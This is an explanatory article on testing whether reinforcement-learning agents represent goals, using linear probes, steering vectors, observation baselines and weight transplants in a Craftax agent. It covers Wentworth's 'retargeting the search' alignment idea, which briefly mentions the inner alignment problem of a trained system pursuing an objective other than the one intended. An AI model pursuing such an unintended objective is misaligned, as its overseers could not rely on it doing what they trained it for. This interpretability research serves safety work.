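# Testing whether an agent represents its goals: baseline probes and steering

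## What does it mean for an agent to represent a goal, and how do probes and steering test it?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Game-playing systems, robot controllers, and language models that operate software are all agents. An observation is the information the agent receives at one time step, such as a grid of symbols, a camera image, or a text prompt. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Some agents also carry a memory from one step to the next, and their actions depend on that too.

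In most modern agents, the policy is a neural network. It turns the observation into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the network ends with a score for every available action. The numbers in between are called activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's observation is an 8-by-8 grid with seven numbers for each square, and each of its three layers has 32 numbers for each square.

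Training adjusts the connections in such a network until the agent collects a lot of reward. Nobody writes a goal into it by hand, so any goal it represents is a by-product of training. People who watch the trained agent tend to say that it is trying to get somewhere. To find out whether anything inside it corresponds to that description, researchers train probes, small classifiers that predict a label such as "the next thing the agent will reach" from the activations. They then try steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the agent runs and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

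### A room with a tree and a rock

Suppose an agent is in a small room with one tree and one rock. It observes the position of everything in the room and the contents of its inventory. Touching the tree yields wood, which becomes a pickaxe. Touching the rock yields a stone only if the agent has a pickaxe, which is then used up. During training, the agent earned one point for each stone.

After enough training, the agent walks to the tree when its inventory is empty and to the rock when it has a pickaxe. Suppose this rule correctly predicts where the agent walks 95 times in 100. The other five are unusual cases, such as a trip that starts right beside the rock.

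### What people call a goal

What is this agent's goal? There are at least five reasonable answers, and they can come apart.

One is the reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, specifies goals. A reward function assigns a number to each experience, and the goal is to maximise the accumulated total, typically with later rewards discounted. Here the reward is one point per stone. But the reward belongs to the training set-up, and the finished agent can run indefinitely without receiving any. The numbers are also partly arbitrary. Abel and Ho point out that two utility functions that differ only in scale and starting point express the same preferences, so "7" means nothing until one knows which preferences it helps to express. The reward function may therefore have no unique form to look for inside the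 network.

A goal can also be an instruction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to walk to a goal square on a grid drawn in text. An instruction like this is part of what the agent observes, which doesn't establish whether the agent pursues it.

The next subgoal the agent will reach, here the tree or the rock, is also distinct from the route it plans to take there. Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. They count an agent as planning only if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. An agent acting from habit can reach many subgoals without planning.

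The last candidate is a persistent internal target. *Subjective functions* (2025) formalizes this with an agent that selects its own goal, stores it in part of its internal state, and alternates between choosing goals and pursuing them. In the toy agent, this would be a set of activations that encodes "rock" as the target from when the agent gets its pickaxe until it touches the rock, even if the rock goes out of view.

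The persistent target is what most people have in mind when they ask whether an agent "really" has goals, and it is close to what psychologists mean. Abel and Ho separate goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational. What marks a goal, on their account, is that it combines with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. The classic test is devaluation. An experimenter trains a rat to run to water in a maze and then moves the water. If the rat, after minimal training, stops running to the old spot, psychologists take this as evidence for a goal representation; if it keeps running there, the run was a habit. One could do much the same in the toy room by putting a pickaxe-dispensing machine next to the agent and watching whether it still trudges to the tree. (This would be a fair test only if the agent had some way of learning what the machine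 does.)

### How a probe works, and what its label measures

The usual choice is a linear probe. For each class k it has a vector of weights wₖ, as long as the list of activations g, and it computes one score per class, a logit:

ℓₖ = wₖ · g

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The probe predicts the class with the highest logit, and a standard formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the toy agent had only three activations, currently (2, −1, 0.5), and training had given the probe a tree vector of (1, 0, 2) and a rock vector of (−1, 1, 0). The tree logit is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and the rock logit is −2 − 1 + 0 = −3. The probe therefore predicts the tree, with a probability above 99%.

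Only the probe's weights change during training; the network stays fixed. To get training labels, researchers record the agent playing, then go back and mark each time step with the object that the agent touched next. Bush and colleagues did this for each square in Sokoban. One of their labels gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never", and they could assign it only after the episode had finished. Across the whole board, these labels trace the route that the agent actually took.

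A probe label usually measures which subgoal the agent reaches next, not any of the other things called goals. An agent that moved around the room at random would also touch objects, and the researcher could label its every step "tree" or "rock" according to which it touched next. If an agent headed for the tree but accidentally ran into the rock, the entire trip would be labeled "rock".

### How steering works

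A probe leaves the agent alone. Steering interferes with it, often by means of the vector that the probe has learned for one class, the probe direction:

g′ = g + αwₖ

Here α scales the added vector. Bush and colleagues mostly used α = 1, which leaves the vector unchanged, and tested other values in an appendix. In the toy example, adding three times the rock vector changes the activations from (2, −1, 0.5) to (−1, 2, 0.5). The tree logit falls from 3 to 0, the rock logit rises from −3 to 3, and the probe now predicts the rock.

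Adding αwₖ always raises the probe's logit for class k by α times the squared length of wₖ, whatever the network is like, so that change in the prediction is not evidence about the network. The evidence comes from the agent's behaviour. If the agent turns round and walks to the rock empty-handed, the later layers respond to that direction. If it carries on towards the tree, the rest of the network makes little use of the direction, at least at that layer and strength.

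### Three criteria for a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any set of activations a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science mean something stronger: a state whose content helps to explain why the system succeeds or fails. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out three criteria for representation and showed how to test them in language models. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. These criteria also apply fairly well to agents, though Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

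Carrying information is the easiest to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the traditional examples: smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature. A good probe is direct evidence of this kind of link, and Harding spells out why. The information that activations h carry about a label Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

that is, the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy loss, cannot in expectation fall below that remaining uncertainty. A low loss therefore guarantees a minimum of information. If tree and rock come up equally often, the label starts with one bit of uncertainty, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the next visit. This is a modest finding. Smoke carries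 information about fire to anybody who looks, and the fire makes no use of it.

Testing whether the system uses the information requires an intervention, because the question is about cause and effect. Harding's test removes the information about one property from the activations, leaves all other information intact, and checks whether performance drops. In a later version of the paper, Harding added that performance must drop in an expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. Removing the information about singular and plural should bring each verb to about 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output is worse, but that is no evidence that it used the information about singular and plural. Similarly, an agent in the toy room should waver between the tree and the rock once the tree-or-rock information is gone. If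 it starts walking into walls, the intervention has probably damaged the agent more generally.

Steering resembles another of Harding's interventions, which pushes the activations towards a label the researcher chooses. It must again leave everything else unchanged, which matters a great deal for goals. The toy agent nearly always has a pickaxe when its next stop is the rock, so the direction that predicts "rock next" may also be the direction for "pickaxe in the inventory". Adding this direction may well make an agent without a pickaxe walk to the rock. The agent would do so because its later layers now process a false inventory, without any change to its goal.

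The most contested criterion is that a representation must be capable of error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing meant carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Harding's statistical measure allows for error, since activations can track the next visit over thousands of steps and still be wrong on one of them. Other philosophical work drops the requirement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits it, and objects that Harding ties representation to one task, which makes the resulting claims less general. This objection has some force for agents,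 because a state that counts as "rock next" in only one room is a very limited kind of goal.

Error is still a useful test of representation, because a mistaken representation can explain failures that otherwise look aimless. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct a map of the grid, including the goal square, from their language model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map, which is consistent with an agent that heads competently for the wrong place. This evidence is correlational. The team also tried to change the agent's behaviour by editing single layers at the prompt positions where they had trained their probes, but these edits had no effect.

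For the toy agent, the most informative cases are those in which its activations don't match what the task requires. Suppose the inventory is empty, so the agent should go to the tree, but its activations indicate the rock, and it goes to the rock and gets nothing. A few hundred such cases would be better evidence of an internal goal than any number of trips on which inventory, activations and behaviour all agree.

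A goal representation is an internal state that carries information about what the agent is pursuing and that the agent uses to choose its actions. Mismatches are the best place to look for such a state.

### Rival explanations of a successful probe

Suppose a probe on the toy agent's activations predicts which object it will visit next with 95% accuracy. One possible explanation is an internal goal, in which some activations are set to "tree" or "rock" and the rest of the network computes how to get there.

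A probe may succeed only because the activations carry information from the observation. The network has to process the agent's inventory, so the activations contain a trace of it, and the probe can learn that a pickaxe predicts rock. That correlation comes from the task structure, meaning the room and its rules. Researchers check for this by training the same classifier on the raw observation, which serves as an observation baseline.

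The agent may also have learned two reflexes, "empty hands, step towards the tree" and "pickaxe, step towards the rock", each of which serves one goal without any planning. These goal-conditioned reflexes affect behaviour, and intervening on them might too, but they don't share a common representation of the current target. An agent built from reflexes would also produce activations that echo its inventory, so a probe can score well because of this echo while the reflexes control where the agent walks.

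Steering can help distinguish an internal goal from reflexes. If the agent has an internal goal, setting it to "rock" should send the agent to the rock from anywhere in the room and around any obstacle, with or without a pickaxe. Under the reflex account, steering might produce a step or two toward the rock followed by incoherent behavior, or it might work only in situations that resemble training.

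### Why the difference matters

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a way to make an AI system safe that rests on two assumptions. The first is that the system forms an internal concept of something people would want it to aim at, such as what its user intends. The second is that it develops a general-purpose search process that can find ways to reach many different targets. If both hold, people could identify the concept and the search process, then point the search at the concept. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. It would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the danger that a trained system pursues some objective other than the one its designers trained for. Somebody would still have to pick the right target, and Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

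Researchers can practice the same steps with few resources by probing and steering a small agent. They have done this with an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft.

The main objection, raised by a reader in the comments under Wentworth's post, is that search takes a lot of computation and training strongly favors efficiency, so trained systems will probably rely on shortcuts that suit one goal. Another reader gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with knowledge about how to win. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its stored endgame results would become useless. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. His example was a maze, where straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination. He also noted that people often take on new jobs and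 work out how to do them.

Neither side had looked inside a trained network to settle the matter. In the toy room, the question is whether a researcher can swap "tree" for "rock" in one place inside the agent and have it still act competently, or whether the agent has only a pair of reflexes and no such place.

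## What did probes and steering find in a Craftax agent?

In *Searching for Goals* (2025), Thomas Bush, the first author of the Sokoban study, trained an agent to play Craftax, used linear probes to look for its current goal, and tried to change that goal by steering. His probes scored well, but so did probes on the raw observation, and steering did not make the agent pursue anything new. He then copied in weights from versions of the agent retrained on other rewards, and this did change what it pursued. He concluded that the agent has goal-conditioned reflexes, which can be partly retargeted, but no long-range reasoning that could be redirected toward a different goal.

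Bush calls the work preliminary, and it covers a single agent. As of November 2025, the selected publications on Bush's home page included the Sokoban study but nothing further on Craftax.

### The game and its chains of tasks

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) presents the game as a hard but fast-running test for learning algorithms. The game generates a new world for every episode. The player starts on the surface and can descend through eight more floors. It must eat, drink, sleep and fight while it gathers materials and makes tools. Reward comes mostly from achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. Each achievement is worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on its difficulty, and counts only the first time in an episode. (The paper's text gives the number of achievements as 65, but its table lists 67, and those add up to the stated maximum of 226 points.)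 The player also loses 0.1 reward for every point of damage it takes and gains 0.1 for every point of health it recovers.

Many achievements have prerequisites. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom et al., 2023) graphs these for Crafter, the simpler game that Craftax extends. To make a wooden pickaxe, the player has to collect wood, place a crafting table and stand near it. The player can then mine stone with the wooden pickaxe, use the stone to make a better pickaxe, and mine iron with that.

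Bush chose the game partly because of these chains. A player who wants iron but has no items has good reason to want wood first. If the agent reasons like this, it should internally represent wood as an instrumental goal (one pursued for the sake of another) while it looks for a tree. Bush also liked that the game has no single end goal and that very different tasks use the same navigation, combat and survival skills. An agent might therefore do well to learn those skills once and apply them to whatever it needs next. The Sokoban agent had shown signs of planning, but Bush considered retargeting infeasible in that game.

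Bush's agent played the version of Craftax that uses symbols instead of images. At each step it receives 8,268 numbers. Most of them describe the 9-by-11 grid of squares around the player: what each square is made of, which item or creature is on it, and how well lit it is. The rest cover details such as the inventory, health, hunger, the current floor, and the direction the player is facing. The agent then picks one of 43 actions. It can try any action at any time, but trying to craft something without the materials wastes a step.

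### The agent

The agent is a Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL) with about 5 million weights. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it processes a buffer of past observations, so it can take account of things no longer in view. Bush trained it for 1 billion steps, which would take a person more than six years at five steps a second, roughly the pace at which Matthews and colleagues played. The training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that makes repeated small changes to the policy in favour of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO is model-free, which means the set-up doesn't require the agent to predict the consequences of its actions.

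Bush used the training recipe from *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, a public code release. Agents trained with that code reached the third level of Craftax, the sewer, which no method in the original Craftax paper had done. According to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), the best agent at the time, which came from the same recipe, averaged 18% of the maximum reward, or about 41 of 226 points. The 25 easiest achievements are worth 25 points in total. Bush does not give his own agent's score, but if it is similar, the agent probably earns most of its reward early in the game, where the chains are short and a player needs little foresight. Failing to find long-range goals in this agent would then be weak evidence about an agent that could finish the game.

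### What the probes found

Bush trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict four things:

- the next achievement for which the agent will earn reward
- the next type of item it will gather
- the next item it will craft
- the next square, among those it can currently see, that it will interact with

All four record what the agent goes on to do. For each one Bush also trained an observation baseline.

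Moon and colleagues had already tried the first of these labels on a PPO agent that played Crafter. Their linear classifier predicted which of 22 achievements the agent would unlock next with 44.9% accuracy, compared with about 4.5% for uniform guessing. They found this surprisingly good, though the classifier was rarely confident, giving the correct answer a median probability of 0.24. They took the result as a sign that the agent had some knowledge of what to unlock next, then developed a training method to strengthen that knowledge.

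Their test is weak evidence about goals for two reasons. Their analysis reports no observation baseline, so some or all of the 44.9% could come from what is visible on the screen. They also recorded the episodes with a separate expert policy, so the labels were what the expert unlocked next, while the activations came from the agent under study. A classifier that predicts these labels correctly is using information about what a good player would do in that situation, which is a fact about the task structure.

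Bush made the same comparison on his agent and included a baseline. He reports that the activation probes and the baseline probes both reached high accuracy on his labels, but he gives the individual accuracies only in a figure. His explanation is that the observation and the inventory often make it clear what to do next.

The observation contains one number for the player's pickaxe, which is 0 for no pickaxe, 0.25 for wood, 0.5 for stone, 0.75 for iron and 1 for diamond. Another number grows with the amount of wood the player is carrying. If the pickaxe entry is 0 and a tree is in view, the next item is very likely wood. If the entry is 0.25 and stone is in view, stone is a good guess. A linear probe can pick up a lot of these patterns by giving weight to a handful of inputs, without any access to the agent.

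The activations had one possible advantage over the current observation, which doesn't list completed achievements. A player who has already defeated a zombie earns nothing for defeating another, but a single observation may not show whether that has happened, while the agent's buffer of past observations might. If the agent kept track of its finished achievements, its activations could therefore predict the next one better than the current observation does. Bush found no such advantage, although he doesn't specify whether his baseline received only the latest observation or earlier ones as well.

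Bush infers from the tie that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation. The result doesn't support a claim that strong, because a linear probe finds only information it can extract with a weighted sum of the activations, and two probes can score equally while using different information. But the tie does remove the main reason to believe that this agent represents its goals. If Bush had looked only at the high probe accuracy, he could have concluded that he had found them.

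The choice of baseline matters just as much for a related study with a more positive conclusion. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a foraging game based on Craftax. Their agent has a memory of 512 numbers and must survive in a 96-by-96 arena by finding food and water, avoiding predators and sleeping. They trained a linear decoder to predict from the memory where the agent would be some number of steps later. In a summary with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that the decoder is highly accurate at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they regard as a strong indicator of planning.

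Their baseline used the agent's average displacement. Comparing against it shows that the memory contains something useful, but not how much of that was also in the observation. Some of it probably was, because the observation in Craftax includes whether the player is asleep, a sleeping agent stays where it is, and their expert agents slept at an average rate of 0.262. But an agent walking to a food patch it remembers, far outside its field of view, must be relying on something the current observation doesn't contain. It would not be surprising if much of the result survived an observation baseline, but the published comparison isn't enough to tell.

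### What steering found

Bush had planned from the start to use the probe directions as steering vectors. If some activations held the agent's current goal, adding the direction for "iron" might replace that goal with iron, and the agent would get a pickaxe and look for some.

Bush reports in a single sentence that steering with the probe directions did not make the agent pursue other goals. He does not report which layers he steered, how strongly, for how many steps, or how he judged whether the agent was pursuing a new goal. He also does not mention a random-direction control or break the result down by label.

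These gaps limit what the failure can show. If the added vectors were too small to affect anything, the agent would have carried on as before whether or not it had a goal representation. If they were so large that the agent acted erratically, steering would have failed for a different reason, and a random vector of the same size would help show whether the direction mattered. The most useful addition would be evidence that the vectors changed the agent's actions at all. Without that, the result mainly shows that the obvious method didn't work, and a probe direction can fail to steer for several reasons even when the agent uses the information the probe detects.

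### Moving weights between agents

Bush's other approach started from the thought that an agent might have goals in its weights even if it doesn't keep an active goal in its activations. Some weights might serve to evaluate actions, so that "step towards the cow" scores well in so far as the agent values cows. He borrowed the method from research on language models, where moving a small share of the weights from a fine-tuned model into the original had recovered much of the benefit of fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on something more specific.)

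He made twelve versions of the game, each with its own reward:

| Type of task | What earns reward | What the agent needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons | Nothing, though weapons help |
| Crafting | Making torches or arrows | Wood and a crafting table, plus coal for torches or stone for arrows |
| Gathering | Mining wood, stone, coal or iron | Nothing for wood, a pickaxe for the others |
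| Placing | Putting stone on water or on lava | Stone, and water or lava within reach |

For each reward, Bush fine-tuned the trained agent for 50 million transitions, a transition being one step of play. He also penalised the absolute size of the change in each weight, which encourages training to get by with few changes. He then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the top k per cent into the original agent, which he calls the base agent. For each weight θᵢ:

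θᵢ(new) = θᵢ(fine-tuned) if |θᵢ(fine-tuned) − θᵢ(base)| is in the top k per cent, and θᵢ(base) otherwise

When k is 0, this is the base agent, and when k is 100, it is the fine-tuned agent. Bush measured the average return under the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

The base agent did as well on the new reward as the fine-tuned agent with a very small k, between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights copied over (0.01% to 1%). This is partly because the penalty pushes training towards solutions in which most weights barely move. The penalty could not guarantee that such solutions existed, but training found them for these twelve tasks.

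Bush repeated the fine-tuning with five different environment seeds, which change the worlds the agent meets, and counted how many of the most-changed weights were common to all five runs. He found significant overlap, whereas five random selections would share practically none. He takes this as evidence that at least some of these weights are relevant to the task.

But random selection is an easy standard to beat, because all five runs started from the same agent and some weights may move a lot under almost any new reward, for instance if they strongly influence the choice of action. The better comparison is with runs on different rewards, where Bush also found notable overlap. It was large for zombies and skeletons, which makes sense if both depend on weights for exploring and fighting. However, he measured the overlap between different rewards for pairs of runs, and the overlap within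 one reward across all five runs at once, so the figures don't directly show how much of the agreement is specific to a goal.

He also copied over the weights for two goals at once, averaging any weight that appeared in both sets. For the main goal of the pair, he calculated how much of the improvement survived:

share retained = (return with both sets − return of base agent) / (return with main set only − return of base agent)

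As an invented example, if the base agent killed 2 cows per episode, the cow weights raised this to 12, and adding the wood-gathering weights lowered it to 10, the agent would retain 8/10, or 80%, of the increase. Bush reports that the agent mostly pursued both goals. The sets of weights therefore seem fairly separate, and an agent can still function with two of them added.

### Reflexes or a search for goals?

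Bush's preferred explanation is that the agent has learned reflexes, such as stepping towards nearby coal and mining it. Fine-tuning on coal would strengthen this reflex relative to the others, and the transplant would carry the extra strength over to the base agent.

In his opening summary, he denies that the agent has any retargetable long-range reasoning, but in his discussion he calls the weight results inconclusive and accepts that the transplanted weights could plausibly evaluate how attractive each action is with respect to a goal. He thinks any such evaluation probably doesn't rely on long-term planning, but none of his experiments tests for planning directly.

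Average return on the crafting tasks over 1,000 ordinary episodes can't show whether the agent plans. An agent that makes many torches has to gather wood and coal and get to a table first, but the ordinary game already rewards each of these steps once per episode. An agent with a separate reflex for each step could make more torches without planning, because fine-tuning had strengthened all the reflexes. To distinguish planning from reflexes, one would have to test the agent where the reflexes lead to the wrong action, for example where the nearest coal is a dead end and the agent has to walk away from it to find a table.

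Even on the most generous view, the transplants fall short of the single retargetable search that Wentworth had in mind. Bush has a separate set of weights for each of twelve goals, and obtained each set by training on a reward for that goal. He notes that it is unclear how to use this to make the agent pursue a goal of one's choice. He speculates that the problem may be smaller for agents built on language models, since these may have learned goals about almost anything from their training text, but the Craftax results provide no evidence for or against this.

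### Did the transplants reveal goals or install them?

The transplanted weights were not the base agent's own, because fine-tuning had adjusted them over 50 million steps. That is nearly four months of nonstop play at human speed, with rewards only for cows, for example. The base agent may therefore have had no significant goal involving cows, and Bush may have created one through fine-tuning.

The argument for an existing goal is that so few weights had to change. Five hundred weights, or even fifty thousand, are unlikely to contain a complete ability to find and kill cows in an unfamiliar world. Most of that ability must already have been in the base agent, as one would expect, since the ordinary game gives a point for eating a cow and the agent must eat to survive. The agent lacked a reason to keep killing cows, because an achievement is rewarded only once per episode. For several of these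 tasks, the fine-tuning may have done little more than keep the agent from stopping where it normally would.

This suggests a middle position in which the skills were there before and the transplant changed their priority. That seems the most plausible view. Whether an existing skill with a certain priority counts as a goal depends partly on the definition. On the definition used here, a goal representation has to carry information about what the agent is pursuing at the time. A fixed set of weights doesn't, because the weights are the same while the agent hunts a cow and while it sleeps.

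Two further experiments would help test whether the base agent already had the goal of hunting cows. The first would damage the supposed cow weights in the base agent without adding fine-tuned replacements. If those weights already served that goal, the agent should pursue cows less but still mine stone as well as before. The second would fine-tune the agent on something the base agent never does. Matthews and colleagues found that their agent with memory completely ignored the achievement for eating a plant, which requires growing one first. If Bush's agent also ignores it, but transplanting a few thousand weights makes it grow and eat plants, then a small transplant can install a new pursuit, and its small size isn't evidence that the base agent already had the goal.

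## What does a probe's accuracy show when a probe on the raw observation does as well?

Linear probes predicted the Craftax agent's next achievement about as well from its raw observation as from its activations, and Bush inferred that the agent does not represent explicit goals. Whether this follows depends on what the activations could contain that the observation doesn't. Information theory strictly limits this, which makes the similar accuracy much less surprising.

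### Activations cannot add information

Let X stand for everything an agent has received so far, g for the activations its network computes from X, and Z for the label. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory,

I(Z; X) ≥ I(Z; g)

where I(Z; X) is the information that X carries about Z. Computation can lose information about the label but cannot create any. This is true even of labels about the future, such as the next object the agent will touch, which the activations themselves help to bring about. Anybody with the agent's complete inputs and a copy of its network could work out the activations, and could then make every prediction that the activations allow.

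*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) calls it nonsensical to search for grammatical information in BERT's vectors. BERT is a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. These vectors cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. They also contain no less, as long as no two sentences produce the same vectors, because one could then recover the sentence from them. On this measure, one knows before training a probe that the vectors contain as much grammatical information as the sentence.

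An agent's complete inputs include past observations, though, and an observation baseline often receives only the present one. A probe on an agent with memory can therefore beat the baseline without contradicting the theorem. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies to explore without external reward. The network had a memory and chose a movement every 100 milliseconds. With several of the training methods, a decoder could predict from the network's internal state whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds, or 80 to 150 choices, later.

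In the training method that best matched real flies, the network receives the fly's sensory input and also a code that specifies which of several learned skills to use. A baseline probe given only the sensory input would lack this code, and could be less accurate than a probe on the activations for that reason alone.

The inequality also assumes that the network's activations depend only on its inputs. If the network chose at random between the tree and the rock and stored the choice, its activations could predict the agent's next visit better than any record of its inputs could. Agents trained with PPO normally use randomness only after the last layer, when they sample an action from the probabilities the network has computed.

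### Information that is easier to use

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that Pimentel and colleagues drew from it. They give the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but only because mutual information is defined with no limit on computation, so breaking the encryption is allowed. The decrypted version is still easier to sort by topic. Similarly, a network can make the information in its input easier to use without adding any.

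To measure this, they extend a theory that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, called V-information. One first fixes a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about the label is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach:

H_V(Z | g) = min over f in V of E[−log f(g)(Z)]

where f(g)(Z) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label. The usable information is then

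I_V(g → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | g)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, so by the data-processing inequality, computation cannot increase it, but computation can increase it when V contains only linear probes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar result in a different way, by proving that the inequality fails when information is measured from the standpoint of a learner with a limited set of examples.

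The effect can be large. Suppose the toy room has two lamps, A and B, each independently on half the time. The agent walks to the rock if exactly one lamp is on, and to the tree otherwise. If a and b are 1 when their lamps are on and 0 when they are off, the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of these two visible bits.

A linear probe on the observation adds up a contribution from each lamp, so it cannot express "one but not both". Its loss is lowest when both lamps have a weight of zero, which gives rock and tree a probability of 50% each in every case. It therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing. A line drawn by hand can get three of the four cases right, but ordinary probe training doesn't favour it, because the loss on the fourth case outweighs the gains on the others. A small nonlinear probe on the same observation scores 100%, because the label equals a + b − 2ab.

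Now suppose one layer of the agent's network computes the product ab and also retains a and b. The label is then a weighted sum of activations, and a linear probe on that layer scores 100%. Against the linear baseline this is a gain of 50 points, and against the nonlinear baseline it is a tie. The gain shows that the network has done some of the work of the prediction, and the tie shows that it had nothing to work with except the observation. (The work need not be a product of training, since random layers can also compute useful combinations, which is why researchers also probe untrained networks.)

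*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports on a six-layer transformer that learned to continue recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The recordings did not explicitly include the subgoals, yet linear probes could predict them from activations deep in the network. Probes close to the output became less accurate when training continued beyond 100,000 steps, so a researcher who probed only the last layer could have underestimated how much information about the subgoals the network represented.

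Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe one can train, because a weaker one underestimates how much information the activations contain about the label. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family, V, as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the label. For agents, the second view seems more relevant, because the later layers can do only a limited amount of further computation on the activations. But those layers are nonlinear, so they may use information that a linear probe misses. It seems best to run both linear and nonlinear probes on both the activations and the raw observation, since a linear probe on the activations and a nonlinear one on the observation measure different things.

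### What a tie leaves open

If a linear probe on the activations and one on the observation score equally well, at least four explanations remain:

- The agent represents no goal, and both probes exploit the task structure.
- The activations at that layer copy the observation, and whatever the agent computes about its goal is elsewhere or nowhere.
- The agent represents a goal, but the observation predicts that goal equally well.
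- The agent represents a goal in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

We can conclude from a lack of gain over the baseline that the agent has no explicit goal only if we can rule out the last three possibilities. Probing every layer addresses much of the second, and nonlinear probes address some of the fourth. The third is harder to rule out because no probe on the same data can exclude it.

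Suppose two versions of the toy agent always go to the rock when they have a pickaxe and to the tree when they don't. One has an internal switch. An early layer sets a single activation to 1 for "rock" or 0 for "tree", and later layers work out a route to that object. The other has only a pair of reflexes. A probe on the observation scores 100% for both agents, because the observation contains the pickaxe. A probe on the activations also scores 100% for both, because the first agent's activations include the switch and the second's contain a trace of the pickaxe. Since the comparison gives the same result whether or not the agent has an explicit goal, it isn't evidence for or against one.

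A tie is evidence against a goal representation only to the extent that such a representation would have let the probe on the agent beat the probe on the observation. We would expect that gain if the goal depended on something the agent saw earlier, or if it were a complicated function of the current observation. The Sokoban agent is an example of the second case, since its probes beat their observation baseline even though the agent sees the whole board. In Craftax, the observation often reveals the next step, so an agent with explicit goals might well have produced the same tie. Bush's result is therefore only weak evidence against explicit goals.

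### Subtracting scores and combining inputs

Two probes can also score equally well while using different information. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of making the comparison. Write o for the observation and Perf for a probe's performance on new data. The usual method, which they call baselined probing, subtracts one score from the other:

baselined gain = Perf(g) − Perf(o)

Their own method, conditional probing, measures what the activations add when the probe has the observation as well:

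conditional gain = Perf(o, g) − Perf(o, 0)

Here (o, g) is the two lists joined end to end, and 0 is a list of zeros that replaces the activations. Any other constant would also work, as would training the second probe on o alone.

To see how the two can disagree, suppose the room contains a tree, a rock, a bush and a well. A bell either rings at the start of a trip or doesn't, and a lamp is either on or off throughout. Both are random and independent, and together they determine where the agent goes:

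| | Bell rang | Bell was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | Tree | Rock |
| Lamp off | Bush | Well |

Halfway through the trip, the observation shows the lamp but no longer the bell. At the layer under study, the activations still encode the bell but no longer the lamp. A probe on the observation can narrow the four objects down to two, so it scores 50%. A probe on the activations also scores 50%, because it can narrow the four down to a different pair. A probe on the observation and activations together scores 100%, so the conditional gain is 50 points. The baselined gain is zero, which looks like a clear negative result even though the activations supply the one bit of the two-bit label that the observation lacks.

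Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case of this in ELMo, a language model with one layer of fixed word vectors followed by two contextual layers. They measured how much each contextual layer adds to the word vectors for predicting a word's part of speech. Subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the two layers was therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already supplied. Conditional probing also visibly changed the part-of-speech results in RoBERTa, a larger model with twelve contextual layers, but not the results for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

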